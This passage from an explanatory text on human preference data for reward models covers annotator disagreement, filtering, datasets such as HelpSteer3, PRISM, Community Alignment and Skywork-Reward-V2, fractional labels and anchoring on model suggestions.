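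Kappa was lower for the Multilingual part, which Translated's annotators labelled, than for the General part (0.857 against 0.896), mostly because the Multilingual answers covered a narrower range. When answers cluster around the middle, the expected disagreement $D_e$ is smaller, so the same observed disagreement $D_o$ gives a lower kappa. Estimating $D_e$ from the spread of the final labels gives a $D_o$ of about 0.87 for General and 0.83 for Multilingual, so two annotators typically differed by about the same amount in both parts.

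In training, NVIDIA multiplied each comparison's loss by its preference strength, so a label of 3 counts three times as much as a label of 1. If one vendor's annotators give higher strength labels for the same difference in quality, their comparisons have more influence on the reward model. A developer who hires several vendors should have them all label some of the same items and compare the labels before merging the data.

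### What the reward models learned

NVIDIA trained reward models on different parts of the dataset and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies their style, so the wrong response is sometimes longer or has more headings and lists. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Random guessing would score 50% on either benchmark.

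| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

Two different NVIDIA models achieved the headline scores of 82.4% and 73.7%, up from previous bests of 70.1% and 64.3%. Combining all the data produced a model worse than either, which suggests that adding data from more specialists doesn't help if they apply conflicting standards.

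The main conflict seems to be over response length. Preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than the others in the three English parts, but only 4% longer in the Multilingual part. When the correct and wrong responses were both short, the English and multilingual reward models were each about 85% accurate. When the correct response was short and the wrong one was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one.

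Reinforcement learning magnified this preference. After NVIDIA trained Llama 3.3 70B with the English reward model, the trained model's average response on one set of test questions grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, it added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composers. Its score on Arena Hard, a test that another model judges, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. With the multilingual reward model, responses stayed about the same length and the score rose only to 69.8. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may like long explanations and that readers can skip what they don't need, but Arena Hard doesn't measure whether human users would agree.

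This kind of bias is common in open preference datasets, where the longer response wins 56% to 63% of comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reduced it without new annotations by changing how much each comparison counts in training. On another dataset, their method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong response, from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the overall score barely changed.

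The code results show how much the guidelines matter. A model trained only on the Code part scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, while one trained only on the smaller STEM part scored 66.7%. The software engineers followed instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark tests only correctness. Their labels may still be useful to a company that wants readable code.

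Newer models have beaten both scores. On RM-Bench, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 96.0%, according to results reproduced in *Patterning in Practice*. On JudgeBench, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.2% for a judge built on the language model Qwen3.5. HelpSteer3-Preference remains valuable mainly because it is thoroughly documented and people supplied all the labels.

### HPSv3 and the strictest filter

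Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) took filtering further in *HPSv3*. They built a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between images for the same prompt, including some real photographs, and used it to train a reward model for image generators.

Annotators had to pass an entrance test. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs of images, and each candidate had to match their verdict on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who guessed would pass less than 1% of the time. The test selected for conventional taste as well as skill, because even the artists' own agreement was only 80%. If this means that a typical artist matched the group's verdict on 80% of pairs, about 37% of such artists would fail the test.

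Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and only pairs with a "confidence level" above 95% went into training. The paper's main text doesn't define this level and elsewhere gives a threshold of 90%. If it means the share of annotators who chose the same image, the vote has to be unanimous, because 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. If it means statistical confidence that the majority isn't due to chance, 14 out of 19 could be enough.

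The filter didn't cover images from the generator Midjourney. For these, the researchers used the choices users had made on the chat platform Discord, and no panel of annotators confirmed them.

Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset. The entrance test may have contributed, but the new dataset also covers a wider range of image quality, and large differences are easier to judge.

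The reward model predicted 76.9% of the choices in the dataset's test set, compared with 65.3% for its predecessor. Most of this gain seems to depend on the larger model that Ma and colleagues started from, rather than on the clean labels alone. When they trained CLIP, an older image model, on the new data, it scored only 63.5%. They also used a loss that lets the model represent uncertainty in each score, but this added only 0.6 percentage points. They didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

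### Should developers discard disputed items?

There are good reasons to discard disputed comparisons. A dispute often means that someone made a mistake, and a reversed label can move a reward model's scores further than a correct one. When the annotators' ratings average close to zero, there is also little reason to name either response the winner. A developer who needs a small, clean dataset may reasonably train only on clear cases.

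However, neither NVIDIA nor Ma and colleagues compared models trained with and without the disputed items. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's summarisation project, where removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate.

Filtering also wastes annotation work. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA discarded 10% of items because of their spread, then left out 22% of the rest because their label was 0. This removed about 30% of the items, most of which had at least three annotations. As in the bank example, the remaining items are easier than average.

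Some of the lost disagreement may be genuine. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyses HelpSteer2 ratings in which several people scored the same response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The scores differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of responses received both low and high scores. In MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison, annotators favoured opposite responses in 46% of cases.

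These figures don't prove that people hold different values. OpenAI's 73% agreement could arise if each annotator independently made a mistake 16% of the time. At that rate, four annotators who share the same standard would still split on about half of all items. But MultiPref's annotators gave fully consistent answers about harmlessness in 87% of comparisons and disagreed far more about helpfulness. This suggests that disagreement depends on the question as well as on carelessness, although many of the pairs may have been equally harmless.

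The right way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that a wide spread may mean the task was too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. If two engineers disagree about whether a program runs, a third can run it, and the item becomes a useful hard case instead of being discarded. Another expert can't settle which of two stories is more engaging, so the developer may do better to record the split, as projects that collect comparisons from many countries do.

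The annotators' written justifications could help separate these cases. For the item rated −3, 1 and 3, a reviewer could check whether one annotator noticed a factual error that the others missed, or whether all three noticed the same things but valued them differently. Reviewing every disputed item would be expensive, but a sample of a few hundred would show which kind of disagreement the filter usually removes.

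## Comparisons from people in many countries: PRISM and Community Alignment

About 40 contractors supplied the comparisons behind InstructGPT. Two later projects recruited people in several countries and published each person's answers separately, so that researchers could study how preferences differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people rated live conversations with 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has more than twice as many annotators and a different method of choosing the responses they see.

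### How PRISM collected ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In the UK and the US, they aimed for samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average.

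Each participant began with a survey about their background, their values and their experience with language models. They also described in their own words how a model should behave, and used a slider to rate the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. Most people rated accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should match their values, where ratings averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides.

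Participants then had six conversations each: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. They wrote the opening message and saw responses from up to four models. They rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues provided no guidelines on what made a response good. They told the models to write at most 50 words to limit the effect of length on the ratings.

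The scores give more information than a single choice. If someone gives four responses 80, 62, 60 and 25, a developer can derive six pairwise comparisons and see that the middle two responses are nearly equal. As with other ratings, scores from different people are hard to compare.

### What PRISM found

People's backgrounds had some influence on what they discussed. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested links between personal traits and topics, and about 11% of them passed a threshold that only 1% would pass by chance.

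The models' popularity also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be noise, because the top-ranked model also differed between random samples of 100 participants.

Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample slightly better on average than representative groups of the same size did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. No model suited most people. Even the most popular one in the US would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it was shown with three others picked at random.

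Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people who gave different ratings had usually asked different questions. To compare ratings on similar questions, Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of near-identical prompts. In one such group, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups, but the groups were small.

### Why more annotators can't fix similar responses

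Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a response that draws on religious faith, and others would prefer secular advice. If all four candidate responses are secular, the annotators' choices may show which length or tone they like, but they can't show who wanted a religious answer, no matter how many people are asked.

This is Zhang, Milli and colleagues' central argument. To find out how often it applies, they used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

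Zhang, Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three responses represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern of choices was similar across the five countries. The researchers suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts weren't political.

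The spread within countries is weaker evidence than it looks. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were evenly split. The main analysis also left out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, which Americans picked 61% of the time. A typical American's position on each dimension therefore rests on about three choices, and someone who made three choices at random would land away from the middle about three-quarters of the time.

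The evidence about models is stronger. All 21 models the researchers tested gave mostly secular-rational and self-expressive responses in English. When a model answered the same prompt four times, at least one of the four answers expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%. Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 850 would give annotators no traditional response to choose, so their choices couldn't show who prefers one. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values.

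### Asking for different responses

Zhang, Milli and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which each response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, without naming any particular value such as religion or security.

For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four ordinary samples from OpenAI's GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. With the new instruction, one response welcomed the chat as a needed break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working for just five minutes. Across the test prompts, the share of response sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

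The researchers then tested whether this helps a model learn. They took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM and made three versions of the dataset with different candidate responses. In each version, GPT-4o acted as an annotator with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional response. They trained Llama models on the annotated data and had the same annotator compare each trained model with its original on 608 other prompts. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect.

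| Preference to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, original PRISM responses | One model, deliberately different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with the new instruction did better than 21 models without it. Different responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of four training methods, two model sizes and four values. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt.

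This is good evidence that similar candidates limit what a model can learn. Using the same judge for labelling and testing is reasonable here because the model had to learn the judge's preferences. But the judge assessed only one value. People also care about accuracy, tone and length, so their choices would probably give a weaker signal. The experiment also measured only how strongly the trained models expressed a value, not whether people would like their responses.

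### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used this method to collect choices from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. It hired them through a data-labelling platform in two rounds in 2025, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Annotators used English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at every turn they chose the best of four responses. Meta told them to rely only on their own opinion. Llama 3.3 70B generated all the responses. At the first turn, three were deliberately different and the fourth was an ordinary response.

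| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgements | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) judgements per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Form of judgement | A score for every response | The best of four |
| Written reasons | Once per conversation | For 44% of choices |

Each judgement in Community Alignment gives only three pairs, one for the chosen response against each of the other three. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that the order of those other three is unknown. PRISM's scores also rank the responses that were not chosen.

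The overlap between annotators is the most useful addition. Meta wrote 1,146 prompts in English and had them translated, and about 69% of the conversations began with one of these. Researchers can therefore compare many people's choices among the same four responses to a prompt. But Meta kept politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects out of the shared prompts. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but several people rarely annotated the same one, so the dataset measures disagreement less well on subjects where it may matter most. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still finds more moral and interpersonal content in Community Alignment than in Anthropic's older dataset.

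Meta wanted each national sample to resemble that country's users of generative AI, but didn't achieve this. Men made up 69% of the annotators in India, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Meta ran the second round partly to recruit underrepresented groups. It also marked a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match target figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though not for education or politics. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta's auditors had to read their explanations.

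The released file identifies each annotator by a code and gives their country, assigned language, age group, gender, education, ethnicity and political leaning. It also contains every prompt, all four responses, the annotator's choice and any explanation, and records whether Meta supplied the opening prompt.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers 92 countries, rather than five, by converting answers from an international values survey into synthetic preference data. This is much cheaper than recruiting annotators in every country, but it assumes that people's general values predict which responses they prefer. Meta's survey gives a reason to doubt this, because value dimensions that distinguish countries in the World Values Survey barely distinguished them on everyday prompts.

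### Storing 60% instead of "A"

The fractional labels from the bank example, which record how annotators divided, also work for reward models. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A majority vote stores "A", while a fractional label stores 0.6. If $d$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the two labels give these losses:

| Score gap $d$ | Predicted share preferring A | Loss with majority label | Loss with fractional label |
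|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Training on the majority label keeps widening the gap between the scores, while training on the fractional label widens it only to 0.41 and narrows any larger gap. The fractional label also has a weaker effect at the start. When the scores are equal, the slope of the loss is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the majority label.

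Even if the score gap is correct, the language model may never write B. In the formula that balances reward against the drift penalty, a 60-to-40 preference multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model writes both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model writes A about 58 times as often as B, or 98% of the time. It would match the 60-to-40 split only if $\beta$ were 1.

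Reward models may also fail to learn which items divide people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotation, which on average has the same effect as using fractional labels. On MultiPref, using every annotation made the model less confident even where annotators agreed, lowering its average prediction from 79% to 67%. But the gaps between its scores distinguished disputed items from agreed ones no better than guessing. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, scoring 0.615 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and was just as accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred.

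### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of reward models and give each one a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the 60-to-40 item, a model that scores A higher could have a weight of 0.6 and one that scores B higher a weight of 0.4.

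Halpern and colleagues measure error as the squared difference between the two shares. A single reward model must rank one response first, so its error on this item is at least $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$. The two weighted models together have an error of zero.

The method adds one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the fractional labels. On this item it would probably favour A, so the ensemble predicts 1 where the annotators gave 0.6.
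2. Train the next one on the remaining error, here $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. A negative target pushes it towards B.
3. Adjust all the weights to reduce the total error, then repeat.

The researchers tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, a dataset whose preferences come from models. Two to four reward models were enough to bring the error below the lowest that any single one could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six.

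That benchmark favours the ensemble because it counts only which response comes first. A single reward model with a score gap of 0.41 predicts the 60% share exactly, but its error on the benchmark is still 0.16. The better argument for an ensemble is that, in the next stage of training, one reward model tends to produce a language model that nearly always writes A, while several can produce language models that respond differently. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues used the reward models to rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train language models with them.

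The individual reward models don't necessarily represent real groups of people. If 40% of annotators are in the minority on each of two prompts, we can't tell from the percentages whether the same people were in the minority both times. Researchers could use annotator codes, like those in PRISM and Community Alignment, to help find out.

Fractions estimated from a few annotators are also imprecise. If 60% of a population prefers A, a random group of ten will favor B 17% of the time and split evenly 20% of the time. Ten annotators can show that people are divided, but they can't reliably distinguish a 60-to-40 split from an even one.

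### Error, real difference or an unclear question?

Whether the 40% should influence training depends on why they chose B. Some disagreement is plainly error. Meta removed more than 350 Community Alignment annotators who repeatedly failed its checks. Some of these checks were gold items in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt, which catch people who aren't reading without penalising unusual opinions. Discarding disputed items, as NVIDIA did, removes more mistakes but also sincere minority views.

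Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects real differences in taste. They read samples of disputed items from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted the likely causes. An item could have several:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
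| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

These figures show how the responses differed, but not why each annotator chose one over another. This method can't count careless clicks because they leave no trace in the text. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, the table makes it hard to attribute all disagreement to carelessness, since reasonable people can differ over whether an answer about gold and silver necklaces should be 53 or 356 words long.

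A disagreement can also mean that the question was unclear. One HelpSteer2 prompt was a request for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server's qualities, and the other began to act as the server. Each fits a possible reading of the request, so adding a sentence to the prompt might resolve the disagreement. Unclear rules also cause disagreement. When OpenAI asked members of the public about its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, some disagreements revealed wording that OpenAI could clarify.

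*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that these causes can interact, since different groups may read an ambiguous text differently. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Telling the two apart usually requires more than one answer from each person.

Suppose six annotators choose a secular response to the message about loss and four choose a religious one. To check whether the disagreement comes from carelessness, a developer could show them the same item again a few weeks later. Careless choices should change more often than sincere ones. The developer could also look at the four annotators' other choices. If they often prefer religious responses, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The second check is easier with Community Alignment, which has 67 judgements per person, than with PRISM, which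 has 19.

The developer could test whether the question was unclear by adding a detail, such as that the user isn't religious. If the four then choose the secular response, the original disagreement was probably about who the user was. If they still choose the religious one, they may have a different idea of what comforts a grieving person.

Written reasons can also help explain why people disagree. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses that OpenAI had generated from differing viewpoints. They then rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. People who support different criteria here disagree about what the answer should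 contain, and they would still disagree if they paid closer attention.

OpenAI released the full set of criteria and a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In their test, the full set matched the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs and the shorter version on 76%. Because the test compares each version with the average, it can't show whether the shorter version serves participants with minority views as well as the full set does.

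## Human and model annotators together in Skywork-Reward-V2

PRISM and Community Alignment needed thousands of annotators because they studied how preferences differ. A developer who wants one general reward model may instead try to get more from a small number of annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a project at Skywork AI in which fewer than 20 annotators verified a small set of comparisons. Those comparisons then guided language models in checking a pool of 40 million.

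The pool came from more than 40 public datasets, and over 99% of the comparisons include text written by models. Each comparison already had a label, so the task was to find out which labels to trust. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on a reward model trained on the starting set of about 80,000.

In Stage 1, people and language models worked through fewer than a million comparisons over eight rounds. In Stage 2, models processed the rest without people.

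### What annotators saw and which tools they could use

Before an annotator saw a comparison, language models described it with five attributes. For a question about the year a treaty was signed, they might be:

| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Task category | Information seeking |
| Objectivity | Objective |
| Controversiality | Low |
| Desired qualities | Correct year, direct answer |
| Guideline for this item | Prefer the response with the right year, even if it is less detailed |

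People checked the attributes of 500 items. They accepted the task category for 96% and the objectivity rating for 87%, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average. A model wrote a separate guideline for each item, whereas other projects wrote one set for all items. The model had therefore already influenced what "better" meant when the annotator began reading. Annotators could edit the attributes of the comparisons they verified.

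NVIDIA prohibited HelpSteer3's annotators from using language models, but Skywork's annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several others. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they asked a language model to run code. They could not leave the decision entirely to a model. Liu and colleagues count the result as human annotation because the annotator remained responsible for the final answer.

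To save annotators time, language models also marked many responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect before the annotators compared them. Annotators still generally read the responses, but a comparison could take as little as ten seconds. That is enough time to read two short answers but hardly enough for two long ones, so annotators may sometimes have relied on the model's judgment.

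The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, they cost between about $8,000 and $82,000 altogether. Some of the researchers annotated without pay.

### How verified comparisons guided the models

Each round of Stage 1 had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons that language models have labelled, and test it on comparisons that people have verified.
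2. For each verified comparison, find unchecked comparisons with similar prompts and attributes. Take more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the new comparisons, with up to eight similar verified comparisons in the prompt as examples. Combine repeated answers from each model, then combine the models' answers.

The number of comparisons to take in step 2 is

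$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the verified answer, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model prefers the wrong response to a chemistry question, the method adds eight similar comparisons. If it is right with a probability of 60%, the method adds four, and at 95% only one.

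This selection can catch some errors that Ground Truth's automated labelling misses. Ground Truth sends people the items on which its classifier is unsure, while Skywork's method also responds to confident mistakes if the verified set contains similar examples.

In Stage 2, the best reward model from Stage 1 checked the remaining labels. If it gave the labelled winner a probability above 50%, the label needed no further annotation. Otherwise, the language models judged the comparison again, with verified examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model on the verified comparisons alone. They kept a label only if this second model and either the best reward model or the language models agreed with it, which left about 26 million comparisons.

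Both reward models learned, directly or indirectly, from the same verified set, so a systematic error in that set could pass both checks. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of the results. These people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that the verified set improved the filter, although people who follow the same protocol may miss the same errors.

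### Can agreement with the verified set show that a method is right?

Liu and colleagues also used several methods to label the verified comparisons again, and measured how often each matched the original answers:

| Method | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
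| Language models and people, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The last method has a built-in advantage because the original answers also came from people who used language models and followed guidelines written by models. A method with the same help tends to repeat the same mistakes. People without language models lose points whenever the original answer depended on a model's fact check, even if the check was wrong.

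As with Ground Truth's 95% requirement, agreement with imperfect labels leaves a method's true accuracy uncertain. If the verified answers are right 90% of the time, a method that matches 93% of them could be 83% to 97% accurate, and one that matches 81% could be 71% to 91% accurate. These ranges overlap, so the unaided annotators could even be more accurate. The table shows how well each method reproduces Skywork's protocol, but outside evidence is needed to tell whether the protocol produces accurate labels.

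Benchmarks supply some of that evidence. PPE Preference contains 16,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench have answers that can be checked. The table shows accuracy on these three and the average over all seven benchmarks in the study:

| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
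| Best earlier open reward model (70 billion parameters) | 64.2% | 64.4% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 83.4% | 80.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with added comparisons whose labels the filter reversed | 79.8% | 87.2% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| All of the project's language models voting together | 75.7% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 86.0% |

The gain on PPE Preference is especially informative because people outside the project made the choices. Even Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average than the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. By contrast, a reward model trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference averaged 68.2%. The new reward models were also useful for training. After reinforcement learning with Skywork's model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat quality, compared with 34.4 with the better of two older reward models.

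### What happened without the human work

Liu and colleagues tested how much people contributed in the first round of Stage 1. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Putting similar verified examples in the language models' prompts increased their gain by 0.9 points.

A further experiment varied the help that annotators received. The reward model started at 71.0:

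| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The attributes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups contained different comparisons, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators could be chance. People and language models each achieved little alone, and most of the benefit came from people who could use models to check facts and code.

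The effect grew over eight rounds. Data filtered with human guidance produced a score of 79.0, compared with 74.2 for data filtered without it and 72.2 for unfiltered data. Liu and colleagues emphasise a larger gap of 8 to 9 points, which also includes the benefit of reversing bad labels. These figures may understate what people contributed, because the version without human guidance still used reward models from the main project that had been trained on human-guided labels.

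These results may not hold for newer models. Most of the language models in the project dated from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset. The project's language models nearly matched the final reward model on the benchmarks when they voted together, so models could already judge well without human guidance in some areas.

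### When people see a model's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found anchoring among crowd annotators who saw a model's suggestions during a deliberately ambiguous task. They left open whether specialists would be more willing to overrule the model.

Model suggestions save annotators time. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a model's labels for the emotions and tone of 40 Polish texts. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled texts without seeing the model's labels, they took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly. The researchers therefore kept the suggestions for another 160 texts.

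The slight fall doesn't show that the suggestions improved the labels, because two people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree with each other and with the model. The study was also too small to measure a modest effect on agreement, and it had no independent answers to compare with the labels.

A simple calculation shows what anchoring can cost. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model and each annotator are right 80% of the time, independently. Annotators who see the model's answer accept it without thinking on half of the items, chosen at random, and judge the rest for themselves:

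| | No suggestion | Model's suggestion shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94.2% | 85.7% |

When annotators see the model's suggestions, they agree more often, but their majority label is less accurate because they share the model's mistakes. If working without suggestions takes 50% longer, five annotators with suggestions cost slightly more than three without them, and their majority label is still less accurate.

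Three anchored annotators can do better than three independent ones if the model is much more accurate than the annotators. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the anchored annotators reach 94.1% accuracy. But the model alone would be slightly more accurate, so the developer would be paying people mostly to repeat its answers.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the model's analysis

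Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, tried to get a model's help without letting it anchor the first judgement. Their dataset concerns AI agents, which can take actions such as sending an email. It has 1,350 comparisons with 3,516 annotations from 599 people. In one item, an aid worker asks an agent to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food. One response gives names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds medical details, including children's arm measurements and signs of malnutrition.

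The annotator marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better response and explained why. After the annotator had answered, the page showed a model's analysis of which information appeared in each response, and the annotator could change any answer before saving it. Tamber and colleagues told the model not to judge privacy or relevance, but even a factual list can influence an annotator. Someone who reads that only one of the two emails was copied to a school nurse may start to regard that as a leak.

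Annotators agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. These figures describe the saved answers. All annotators of an item could see the same analysis, which may have raised agreement. A developer who stores both the first and final answers can measure this effect and check whether the changes corrected oversights or just followed the model.

The method loses most of the time savings because annotators do the whole task themselves and then read the analysis. A faster compromise would be to show suggestions on most items but hide them on a random sample. If annotators choose the model's answer much more often when they can see it, anchoring is a likely cause, although some of the difference may come from errors the model helped them notice.

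A model's help also can't make up for information that annotators aren't given. Annotators agreed on omissions 75.8% of the time, but they marked only 16.5% of responses as having one, so chance agreement was about 72% and kappa was 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa mainly to the rarity of omissions. But annotators also hadn't seen the emails and records the agent had read, so they often couldn't know what was missing.

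### Giving human guidelines to model annotators

Developers can also give models the guidelines they wrote for people. Two studies tested this on a collection of medical abstracts in which people had marked disease names. The rules are hard to guess. For example, "APC" counts as a disease term even in "APC gene", because it is also the name of a disease. A model had to mark the right words and choose the right category. The scores are F1:

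| Study and model | Short instruction | Human guidelines | Guidelines revised by a model | Guidelines revised by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2026, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 | Not tested |
| 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Not tested |
| 2026, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 | Not tested |

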